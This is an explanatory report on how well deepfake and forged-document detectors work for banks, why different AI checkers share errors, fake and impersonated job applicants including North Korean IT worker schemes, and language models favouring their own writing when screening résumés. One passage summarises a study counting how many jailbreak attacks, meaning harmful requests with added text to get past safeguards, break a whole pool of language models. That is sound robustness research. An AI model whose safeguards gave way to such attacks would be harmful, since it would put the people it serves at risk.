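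The researchers then ran nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUROC ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only from 44.0% to 69.7% on the new clips. With its threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the best detector would miss 36% of the fakes and flag 36% of the genuine clips. Another detector had an AUROC of 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated a generated clip as more genuine than a real one.

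Old training data explains much of this. The researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, although it had trained on neither. It did not improve on Kling 3.0. Training on a different generator, Wan 2.2, left the average almost unchanged, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it. A supplier that retrains its detector on clips from one new generator therefore can't assume the detector will work on clips from others.

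These results are better evidence of the risks of outdated detectors than of how well banks' detectors work. Shykula and colleagues tested no commercial products, and their clips show public speakers rather than applicants turning their heads on request.

Detectors' accuracy also depends on the quality of real-world footage. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFake-MIX, a collection of more than 50,000 video clips with forgeries from 26 methods. It includes clips from TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms, with the captions and filters that users had added. All eight detectors tested lost accuracy on the social-media clips, and one fell from 99% on a standard benchmark to 69%. Training on DeepFake-MIX improved detectors' accuracy on these clips.

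Captions and stickers should not appear in a bank's app, so a fall that large may not occur there. Retouching is more relevant because some phones smooth or brighten faces, which can get an honest applicant flagged or help a fraudster pass. In tests of one detector, Yang and colleagues found that heavy skin smoothing raised false alarms from 27.1% to 39.3%, and heavy brightening raised missed forgeries from 21.7% to 35.0%.

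### Forged identity cards

Researchers can rarely publish real identity documents, let alone tamper with them. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) instead invented 13 card designs in ten languages. They printed 362 plastic cards with real faces and made-up personal details, then captured each one with two phones and an office scanner. They used AI tools to swap the faces or rewrite some of the text in these images, as an attacker might before an injection attack.

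One study tested four published detectors without retraining them. It set each detector's threshold to let through 10% of the forgeries in a trial set, then ran the detectors on 1,085 forgeries and 300 images of genuine cards in new designs.

| Detector | Face swaps missed | All forgeries missed | Genuine cards rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 28.0% | 4.0% | 47.7% |
| TruFor | 34.7% | 4.9% | 62.0% |
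| FatFormer | 24.0% | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| UniFD | 7.3% | 8.3% | 92.7% |

The low totals for missed forgeries make the detectors look better than they are, because 935 of the 1,085 forgeries had altered text and only 150 had a new face. MMFusion and TruFor caught almost all the altered text. The text-editing method pasted in new letters with fairly abrupt edges, which both detectors are good at finding, whereas the face-swapping tool blurred the new face into its surroundings. FatFormer and UniFD missed few forgeries mainly because they rejected nearly everything. They shrink each image to 224 pixels across, which probably wipes out the traces around small letters.

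NIST's limit for document checks is 10% for both missed forgeries and rejected genuine documents. All four detectors met the limit for missed forgeries overall, but even the best rejected almost half of the genuine cards. The thresholds had worked for the trial cards but failed on designs that were new to the detectors.

In *IDSPACE*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a checker's test results depend on the test documents. Their software generates artificial identity documents for such tests, and they released 359,240 of them, covering ten European document types. The software adjusts fonts, noise and sharpness until the artificial cards resemble a few sample cards and existing detectors give both the same verdicts.

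In one experiment, five detectors judged pairs of cards with the same photo, personal details and type of fraud. Verdicts on the two cards matched only 65% of the time when an older method generated the second card, but up to 96% of the time with the new method. With the older method, small differences in rendering therefore changed about a third of the verdicts. A detector's score on artificial cards may not predict how well it works on real ones unless someone has checked how closely the two kinds of card match.

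Detectors can also score well when their training documents closely match the test documents. Those trained on IDSPACE documents were 95.4% to 99.6% accurate on a separate collection of mock cards. The frauds in that test used the old-fashioned method of copying a field from one card onto another. Xie and colleagues tested no commercial checkers and left out altered portraits. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, which cards their software had generated, its accuracy was close to chance.

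Detectors that give the whole picture one score have trouble with small edits. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's detector, at its fixed threshold, caught only 41% to 53% of the images from four tools that repaint part of a photo, although its AUROC for those tools was about 98%. Most of each picture was genuine, which pulled the score down. The same effect helps a forger who replaces only the portrait on a real card.

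### What a laboratory certificate covers

A supplier can also have an independent laboratory test its liveness check. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for these tests, testers stage presentation attacks and count how many succeed. They report the result separately for each type of attack, along with the share of genuine people the system rejects. The standard doesn't cover injection attacks, but a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers them in a similar way.

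A certificate shows that one version of a product resisted a particular set of attacks. It does not show how often other attacks would succeed, such as those using a face-swapping tool released a month later. Even if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate for the tested attacks could still be as high as 1%, and a fraudster who can keep applying may need only one success. These tests also do not cover the document check. The bank's choices, such as its threshold and which phones it accepts, can differ from the laboratory's.

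### One million checks

Suppose a bank runs 1,000,000 checks and 1% of the applicants use forgeries. A detector with Reality Defender's VendorBench rates, used here only as an illustration, would catch 83.5% of the 10,000 forgeries, or 8,350, and miss 1,650. It would clear 90.5% of the 990,000 genuine cases and wrongly flag the other 94,050. About 8% of its 102,400 flags would be correct.

Most flags are wrong because there are 99 genuine applicants for every fraudster, so even a detector that is right about nine times in ten flags many more genuine applicants than fraudsters. The share of correct flags would rise to about half if one applicant in ten used a forgery, and fall below 1% if only one in a thousand did.

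Other published rates give different trade-offs. BitMind's come from Deepfake-Eval-2024, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine items.

| Rates used | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, VendorBench | 8,350 | 1,650 | 94,050 | 8% |
| Neural Defend, VendorBench | 9,870 | 130 | 141,570 | 7% |
| BitMind, images | 5,800 | 4,200 | 9,900 | 37% |
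| BitMind, video | 2,360 | 7,640 | 9,900 | 19% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. They do show that a detector set to raise few false alarms can miss many fakes. BitMind's would miss 42% of the fake images and 76% of the fake videos.

Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that an organisation could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review. At these rates, that seems wrong for a bank, which would turn away at least 94,000 honest applicants to stop fewer than 10,000 fraudsters. The number of honest applicants turned away is very uncertain, and given the margin of error on 21 images, it could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 290,000 for Reality Defender.

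### The forgeries nobody counts

The bank in this example would see only 102,400 flags and 897,600 passes. By investigating the flags, it could learn that about 8% were right. But its records would list the 1,650 missed forgeries as genuine customers, like the other 895,950 people who passed. Without knowing how many forgeries got through, the bank couldn't work out what share it caught.

Some missed forgeries are discovered later, when a victim complains or police trace stolen money. That can take months, and the evidence may be ambiguous. A fraudster who borrows in a false name and disappears can look like an ordinary customer who stopped paying. Other fraudulent accounts may sit unused or never attract attention.

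Checking a random sample of accepted customers would help, but only about one in 540 of them got through with a forgery, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. The bank would also need a better check than the original detector, such as reading the passport chip or seeing the customer in person, because running the same detector on the same images would give the same results.

If a supplier retrains its detector on the forgeries a bank has confirmed, most of the new examples will be of kinds the detector already catches. Forgeries it missed may even enter the training data labelled "genuine".

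A bank can submit its own forgeries and count how many pass, as the researchers did. This gives a real miss rate, but only for the forgeries its testers thought to make. The bank can also run two detectors and compare their catches. Suppose each catches 800 forgeries and 640 of those are the same. The second detector has then caught 80% of the forgeries the first one caught. If it catches 80% of all forgeries, there are 1,000 in total, and 40 got past both detectors. This estimate works only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If both miss the same kind of forgery, the real number missed could be far higher than 40, and the bank couldn't tell from its figures.

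## Do different AI checkers fail on the same cases?

Different AI checkers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, although the overlap varies widely between pairs. In tests on ordinary images, some pairs of detectors made almost unrelated errors, but 94 of 600 fakes got past all ten detectors of one type. Those images came from news and social media rather than from passports or liveness checks, so they are indirect evidence about identity checks. How much the overlap matters depends partly on how many forgeries each check misses on its own.

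### How correlation changes the number missed

Suppose two checks each miss a share p of forgeries. If their errors are unrelated, p × p get past both. The correlation r measures how far the errors overlap beyond that. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same forgeries. The share that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each check misses 10% of 100,000 forgeries, the formula gives these totals.

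| Correlation (r) | Forgeries that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 |
| 0.35 | 4,150 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation between two checks' misses lets many more forgeries past both, and the proportional increase is larger when each check misses fewer. If each check missed 1% of forgeries, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number getting past both from 10 to 109 per 100,000.

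Measuring how often two detectors fail on the same images requires comparing their verdicts image by image. Their individual scores aren't enough, because two detectors that each miss 50 of 100 fakes could share all 50 misses or none. If their errors were independent, they would share about 25. Deshmukh and colleagues released the evidence for each image in their 100-image test, which should make this comparison possible.

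### Shared misses among image detectors

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) compared four detectors on 200 images posted on X, all from one OpenAI image generator. Three of the detectors are free to download, and the fourth is Hive's commercial service. The highest correlation between any two detectors was 0.35, between Hive and one of the free detectors.

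Hive missed 32 of the fakes and the other detector missed 41. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed about 7 of the same images, but a correlation of 0.35 implies 17. Four images got past all four detectors, compared with about one expected if errors were unrelated. These numbers are small, and Hive seems to have already been able to recognize the generator's images, since it named that generator as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 fakes it caught.

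A larger test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests more overlap in failures. It ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly in connection with news events and public claims. The detectors were ten conventional image detectors, six language models adapted for forensic work and eight general-purpose models such as Gemini. Of the 600 fakes, 222 (37%) passed as genuine on at least 18 of the 24 detectors.

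All ten conventional detectors missed the same 94 images. Given how many each one missed separately, unrelated errors would have left about 23.

Misses overlapped less between detectors of different types. Gemini missed 240 fakes and B-Free, one of the conventional detectors, missed 382. They had 161 misses in common, barely more than the 153 expected by chance. The table compares this pair with two of Ali's. Its chance figures and last two correlations were calculated from the published counts.

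| Pair of detectors | Source | Fakes tested | Missed by each | Both miss, by chance | Both miss, in the test | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive and a free detector | Ali | 200 | 32 and 41 | 7 | 17 | 0.35 |
| Two free detectors | Ali | 2,000 | 299 and 418 | 62 | 86 to 104 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Gemini and B-Free | Yu and colleagues | 600 | 240 and 382 | 153 | 161 | 0.06 |

Gemini's apparent independence may not carry over to identity checks. General-purpose models draw on captions, visible watermarks and news reports, none of which help with a selfie from an unknown applicant. Kimi, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. When cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim from 12 posts, the share these models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points.

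Small edits are a more worrying shared weakness. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and in 17 of those pairs most detectors accepted both versions. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit. Replacing only the portrait on a real identity card is also a small edit.

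False alarms overlap too. Two of Ali's free detectors flagged 336 and 110 of 2,000 genuine photographs. If their errors were independent, about 18 photographs would be flagged by both, but at least 32 were. So an honest customer rejected by one bank's software is somewhat more likely than other customers to have trouble at the next bank, even if it uses a different product.

### What the checkers have in common

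Developers who work separately may still train on the same images, start from the same pretrained model or use the same software. Banks may also buy from the same supplier. The evidence that these overlaps cause shared errors is stronger for some than for others.

The argument about training data is mainly theoretical. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two reasons why models trained on one dataset might all fail on the same case. The first is that training starts from random settings and may, by bad luck, arrive at a poor rule. Retraining from a different random start can then produce a model that gets the case right. The second is that the dataset lacks the examples needed to learn the case, which retraining on the same data does little to fix.

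Suppose one in every 10,000 images a developer might collect comes from a particular forging method. A random training set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of that method. If it contains none, every detector trained on it could miss the method, whatever the detector's design. With 50,000 images, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%. But even a very large set won't contain examples of a forging method invented after the developer collected the images.

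Many detectors also start from a pretrained image model that can already recognise ordinary objects. Two of Ali's free detectors, the second pair in the table, both use SigLIP2. If this shared model caused most of their errors, they should miss mostly the same fakes, but their correlation is only about 0.1. One of them also uses a second pretrained model, DINOv2, which may have made their errors less alike. One pair can't settle the question, but it suggests that sharing a pretrained model doesn't necessarily make detectors miss mostly the same fakes.

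Detectors can be much more alike than this. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combined three free detectors that together produced five scores. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector, AIDE, trained on different images. Two AIDE versions with the same architecture were the least diverse pair in the system, so training on different images did not make them as independent as detectors with different designs.

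The three AIDE versions also shared software that selects four small patches of each picture for closer analysis, so when it failed, none of them returned a score. Separately, a bug on Apple computers made every AIDE score invalid, and the combined system substituted other values without warning. It gave the same document a 100% probability of being AI-generated on one run and 2% on another. Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss such faults. None of the 2,080 images in the main evaluation caused a detector to fail in this way.

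When two banks run the same version of a product at the same threshold, their checkers' failures have a correlation of 1. It is harder to say how much independence a bank gains by buying a different product from the same company, or a product from another company. The most extensive evidence on this question comes from language models.

### Wrong answers from 350 language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

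Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the second set, and so did models with the same base architecture, by about 8 points. But more accurate models also tended to share wrong answers even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A bank that buys from two suppliers to get independent checks could face a similar problem, because it may not be able to see what their products have in common.

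The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. A model's error was the gap between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

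They then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but far from all of it. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the exclusion was a mistake.

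These are older models, from the generation of GPT-4o mini. *Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems already in use and found that the same people tend to get the same result from different systems.

### How many attacks does it take to break them all?

The studies so far count errors on a fixed set of cases, but a fraudster can look for new cases that fool several checkers at once. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure for this situation that counts the distinct attacks needed to break a whole pool of models. An attack here is an input altered to make a model fail.

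Systemic adversarial robustness is k/M, where M is the number of models in a pool and k is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of them. A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. If the target is to break all the models in a pool of eight, the score is 1/8 when a single attack works on every model and 1 when every model needs its own attack. A low score means that the models share weaknesses, even if each one is hard to break.

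Trying every combination of attacks would take far too long, so the researchers' program looks for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. This method can overstate k, because a better search might find a smaller set of attacks.

The researchers tested the measure on language models, using harmful requests with extra text designed to get past the models' safeguards. In a pool of eight models from five developers, breaking all eight took an average of 5.4 attacks. The average fell to 4.1 after the models were trained further on outputs from a single "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1 (a form of distillation), and to 3.8 after more training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the average went from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

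Extra training can weaken each model's safeguards separately, which could explain part of the drop. In a pool of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the systemic measure fell by 15.0%, more than the 5.3% fall in individual robustness. But the main comparison is between the same models before and after training. A comparison with models trained on several different teachers would show more clearly how much of the effect comes from sharing a teacher.

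An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to forgery detection because it used image classifiers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied classifiers on labels from one teacher. Afterwards, fooling 85% of the pool took substantially fewer altered images, although individual classifiers were not noticeably easier to fool. Suppliers that use the same large model to label their training images might create a similar problem without any supplier seeing a drop in its own test results.

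The attacks in these experiments relied on full access to the models' internal workings. Someone applying for a bank account usually sees only whether the application succeeded, which makes finding an attack that works much slower.

### Why firms might choose the same algorithm anyway

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published the best-known model of monoculture in 2021. In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, taking turns in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private algorithm, which makes errors independently of the other firm's, or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate.

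Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can each prefer a shared hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, and still make worse hires on average than if both had used their own algorithms. When both use the shared algorithm, the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking as the first, and neither uses the information in its own algorithm.

Similarly, each bank has good reason to buy whichever detector scores best. If they all buy the same one, their detectors will all miss the same forgeries. However, the model is about choosing the best of a few candidates, and its conclusion depends on how much better the shared algorithm is.

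### The case against worrying about monoculture

Raghavan has since criticized the wider argument against algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the usual objections to it, mainly in hiring, and find most of them weak.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single hiring algorithm won't necessarily shut the same people out everywhere, which is the most common objection to using one. The number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the person the first firm hires leaves the market and the runner-up moves to the top of the list. The algorithm may change who goes without a job, but using several algorithms can also leave out an entire group,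 even if none of them ranks that group last. A single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and fix, because every result traces back to one ranking.

Another worry is that when every firm uses the same algorithm, a trick that raises a candidate's score works at all of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen if the shared algorithm is simple. But when firms use different algorithms, a candidate can pick one firm and learn to game its algorithm. A shared algorithm that averages many different assessments may be harder to game than any one of them alone.

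Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information when firms share one algorithm more seriously. Independent algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, and they may also find good candidates whom a single algorithm would never try. But real algorithms already make correlated errors, so truly independent ones may not exist. Firms also have a reason to seek information their competitors lack, and a single system can combine many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined system chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building the combined system may not be practical.

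In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question the measurements themselves. They argue that models can only agree "too much" relative to some expected amount, which the researcher has to choose. Two of the three have also worked on the other side of the argument, including Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study of 350 language models.

One reason two models might fail together is that some questions are hard. Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is:

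Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting this formula is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain. When they reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice results, most of the excess agreement that Kim and colleagues had found shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

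The same thing could happen with forgeries. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 forgeries are easy and two detectors catch them all. The other 20,000 are hard, and each detector misses half of them, independently of the other. Each misses 10,000 forgeries, or 10% of the total, and both miss the same 5,000. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, even though the detectors share no data, software or supplier. Difficulty might also explain, at least partly, why the 94 images fooled all ten conventional detectors.

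*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides another example of how the choice of baseline affects the result. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it seems, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always gave unrelated answers close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

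The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, because their method treated any question these models all got wrong as just hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the OpenAI models looked more alike. A test that includes only the members of a monoculture can therefore miss it. In the more varied of their two datasets, models still clustered by developer and model family after allowing for difficulty, and Jo and colleagues conclude that it shows some monoculture. They could not tell whether the other dataset does.

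### When someone is looking for the weak spot

The reply about exclusion depends on scarcity, so it mostly fails for identity checks. A bank can accept everyone who passes instead of dividing 90 accounts among 100 applicants, and one fraudster can open accounts at many banks. Hedden and Raghavan say that if firms accepted everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. Identity checks work this way. No place opens up when somebody else is accepted, so an honest applicant with an odd-looking licence is worse off with a shared detector than with several different ones.

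The point about difficulty also applies here, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A bank loses the same money whether a forgery gets past both detectors because it is hard to detect or because the detectors share training data. The cause matters mainly when choosing a remedy, since a new supplier may not help with forgeries that are hard for every detector.

A fraudster can also choose to submit only hard forgeries. In the example above, someone who worked out which 20,000 were hard and made 100,000 like them would get 25,000 past both detectors, five times as many as before. Yet the correlation on this new set would be zero, because each detector still misses half of the hard forgeries independently. A low correlation on last year's forgeries therefore gives little assurance against someone who adapts. A bank needs to measure how often the products it uses miss the same forgeries, testing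 them on the kinds it now faces.

An adversary changes the argument most by gaming the detectors. Suppose ten banks each miss one forging method in ten. A fraudster who tries a randomly chosen method once at every bank will average one successful application, whether the banks share a detector or use ten unrelated ones, so monoculture is no worse on this simple count. With a shared detector, the fraudster usually gets nothing and occasionally gets into all ten banks, while with unrelated detectors the number of successes varies less from one method to the next.

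The difference appears when the fraudster reuses a method that worked. With a shared detector, a method that succeeds at one bank will work at the other nine until the supplier fixes the flaw. With unrelated detectors, the fraudster has to search for a new method for nearly every bank. Hedden and Raghavan are right that someone can still pick one bank and learn to beat it, so variety doesn't protect the weakest bank, but it does make a successful method less useful elsewhere. The advantage of a shared supplier is that a single update can close the gap for all ten banks, but only after somebody has noticed the forgeries getting through.

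## Can employers tell a real applicant from an invented one?

Employers often can't tell, partly because many never check. A remote employer may interview someone four times, run a background check and send out a laptop without confirming that they are the person named on the application. US prosecutors have described hundreds of companies that hired North Korean IT workers who used false names. Many of those workers used the identities of real Americans, so checking only for invented identities would have missed them.

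### From application to first day

KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist cyberattacks, hired a remote software engineer in 2024 who turned out to be a North Korean IT worker. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) describes how he got through. He applied under a stolen US identity, with a photo altered to match his own face. Staff interviewed him by video four times and confirmed that he looked like the photo. The background check came back clear because the stolen identity had a clean record. The company contacted his references only by email. He began loading malware as soon as he logged in to his new laptop. This triggered an alert, and the security team cut him off after 25 minutes.

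KnowBe4 checked the applicant repeatedly, but it compared his face with a picture he had supplied and searched another person's records. Most steps in remote hiring have a similar gap unless the employer adds identity proofing.

| Step | What the employer examines | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Résumé, cover letter, online profile | The applicant is the person named |
| Video interview | Face, voice and answers | The face belongs to the name |
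| Background check | Records under that name | The applicant owns the name |
| References | Replies from contacts the applicant gave | The contacts are genuine |
| Laptop delivery | An address | The new employee lives there |
| First day | A working login | The person logging in is the person interviewed |

Identity proofing before an offer would test whether an applicant's face matches the claimed identity, but not whether the same person does the work each day after being hired. An employer needs to know both, whereas a bank mostly needs to know who owns an account.

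### Polished applications, stand-ins and false identities

Reports about "fake applicants" often combine three different things: real people who use AI to write applications under their own names, candidates who have somebody else take the interview, and applicants whose whole identity is invented or belongs to someone else.

In a late-2024 survey of 3,290 candidates by the research firm Gartner (2025), 39% said they had used AI when applying. About half of those users had it write text for a résumé or cover letter, and 29% of them, or roughly one in nine candidates overall, used it to answer assessment questions. AI-written answers can mislead an employer about an applicant's skill even when the applicant's name is genuine.

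The main figure for stand-ins comes from a separate Gartner survey of 3,000 candidates in 2025. Six per cent admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone else pose as them. Some candidates presumably lied, so the true share could be higher. But the question covers any impersonation, including a friend taking a phone interview, so the figure is not an estimate of deepfakes or invented people.

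The best-known count of false identities comes from Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection. *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025) reports that Pindrop advertised one senior software developer job, ran its own technology on the applicants, and concluded that about 100 of the 827 applications, or 12%, used fake identities. The count covers only the kind of job that fraudsters seek most, and Pindrop profits from concern about fake applicants. Without an independent check, some of the 100 could be false alarms, and Pindrop could have missed others.

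Morse also cites a survey by the careers site Resume Genius in which 17% of hiring managers said they had met candidates using deepfakes in video interviews. Each manager may see hundreds of candidates, so this is not the share of candidates who use deepfakes. The figure also depends on how well managers can recognise a deepfake.

Gartner also predicts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. It doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached the figure or what it counts as fake. Lundin repeats the forecast as one in four *applicants*, which is a much stronger claim, because one fraudster can submit many profiles. If 99 honest people submit one profile each and one fraudster submits 33, only 1% of the people are frauds, but a quarter of the 132 profiles the employer has to sort through are fake.

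### North Korean IT workers

Court cases provide firmer evidence, because prosecutors have to identify employers, payments and victims. In the usual scheme, a worker abroad gets a remote job under an American identity. The employer sends a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running alongside others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls it remotely, so the employer sees a US connection.

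Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at home in Arizona from 2020 to 2023. Lundin reports that it involved 309 US employers and more than $17 million in salaries. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in July 2025. Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped workers use the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They received sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026, as reported in the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026).

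Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The next month, prosecutors announced charges over a scheme that had earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, links the scheme to the Texas raids, but Greig reports that the Justice Department did not respond when asked whether they were connected. In *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (North Texas e-News, 2026), an FBI official said each seized laptop potentially represented one company that had hired a worker. But the 187 devices include switches for controlling computers, so they don't represent 187 employers.

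Lundin gives a total of 479 corporate victims in US prosecutions by May 2026, but this is exactly the sum of Chapman's 309 employers, Didenko's 40 and the 130 in a large 2025 action, so a company that appears in more than one case may be counted twice. The amount of money is also uncertain. Lundin cites UN officials' estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year worldwide, while the US Treasury put 2024 alone at nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Proceeds in the Chapman, Wang and Texas-announced cases averaged roughly $40,000 to $55,000 per employer, which is low for a software job and suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time.

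These prosecutions mainly show the use of stolen identities and paid helpers. AI also plays a part, and the National Law Review quotes an FBI warning about face-swapping software in video interviews. But an October 2026 FBI notice, quoted by Greig, describes North Korean workers paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs and attend interviews. They also pay Americans to appear on camera, take urine tests and submit fingerprints.

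Deepfake detectors and liveness checks don't help against a hired stand-in, because the video shows a live person. Sometimes the name is right too. In October 2026 a 62-year-old defence contractor pleaded guilty to letting others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026). His document, face and records could all have matched. The scheme had limited success, though Kapko doesn't attribute that to identity checks.

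### When one model writes and judges

AI screens many applications before any interview. Suppose an applicant uses a language model to rewrite her résumé and the employer uses the same model to rank candidates. If the model gives higher scores to writing like its own, she moves up the list without being better qualified, and someone who wrote his own résumé moves down.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models became common. Nine models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, shown in random order, and picked the stronger.

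The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 82, which means it would choose its own summary over a comparable human one about 91 times in 100. Three of the models kept choosing their own summaries even when human raters preferred the human version.

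Models showed much less bias against one another's writing. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 and 15.5 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human ratings as the standard of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant.

In a simulated shortlisting, five candidates with human-written summaries and five with AI-written versions competed for four interviews. Candidates whose summaries were written by the model doing the judging were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

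The large gaps partly reflect the test itself. The judge saw only two summaries of the same career, so it could compare only the writing, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a near-certain win. Real screeners usually see the work history too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference the work history makes with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations.

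When the judges saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. That advantage fell to 0.12 points when the judges also saw the CV. With the CV present, the strongest preference any judge showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically none.

Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 strongest candidates for each job letters written by one model and the 25 weaker ones letters written by another. The worst pairing of models pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, on top of about two already displaced by random variation in the scores. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't show whether the large gap that Xu and colleagues found between AI and human writing has shrunk.

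Xu and colleagues suspect that the preference arises because models recognise their own output. But Pagan and colleagues found that ordinary features of the writing, above all how closely the letter resembled the job advertisement, accounted for almost all of the effect of the writer's identity. This suggests that a model mostly rewards a style that it also happens to produce. That explanation seems to fit the newer results better, because the judges largely agreed on which letters were best when they saw no CV.

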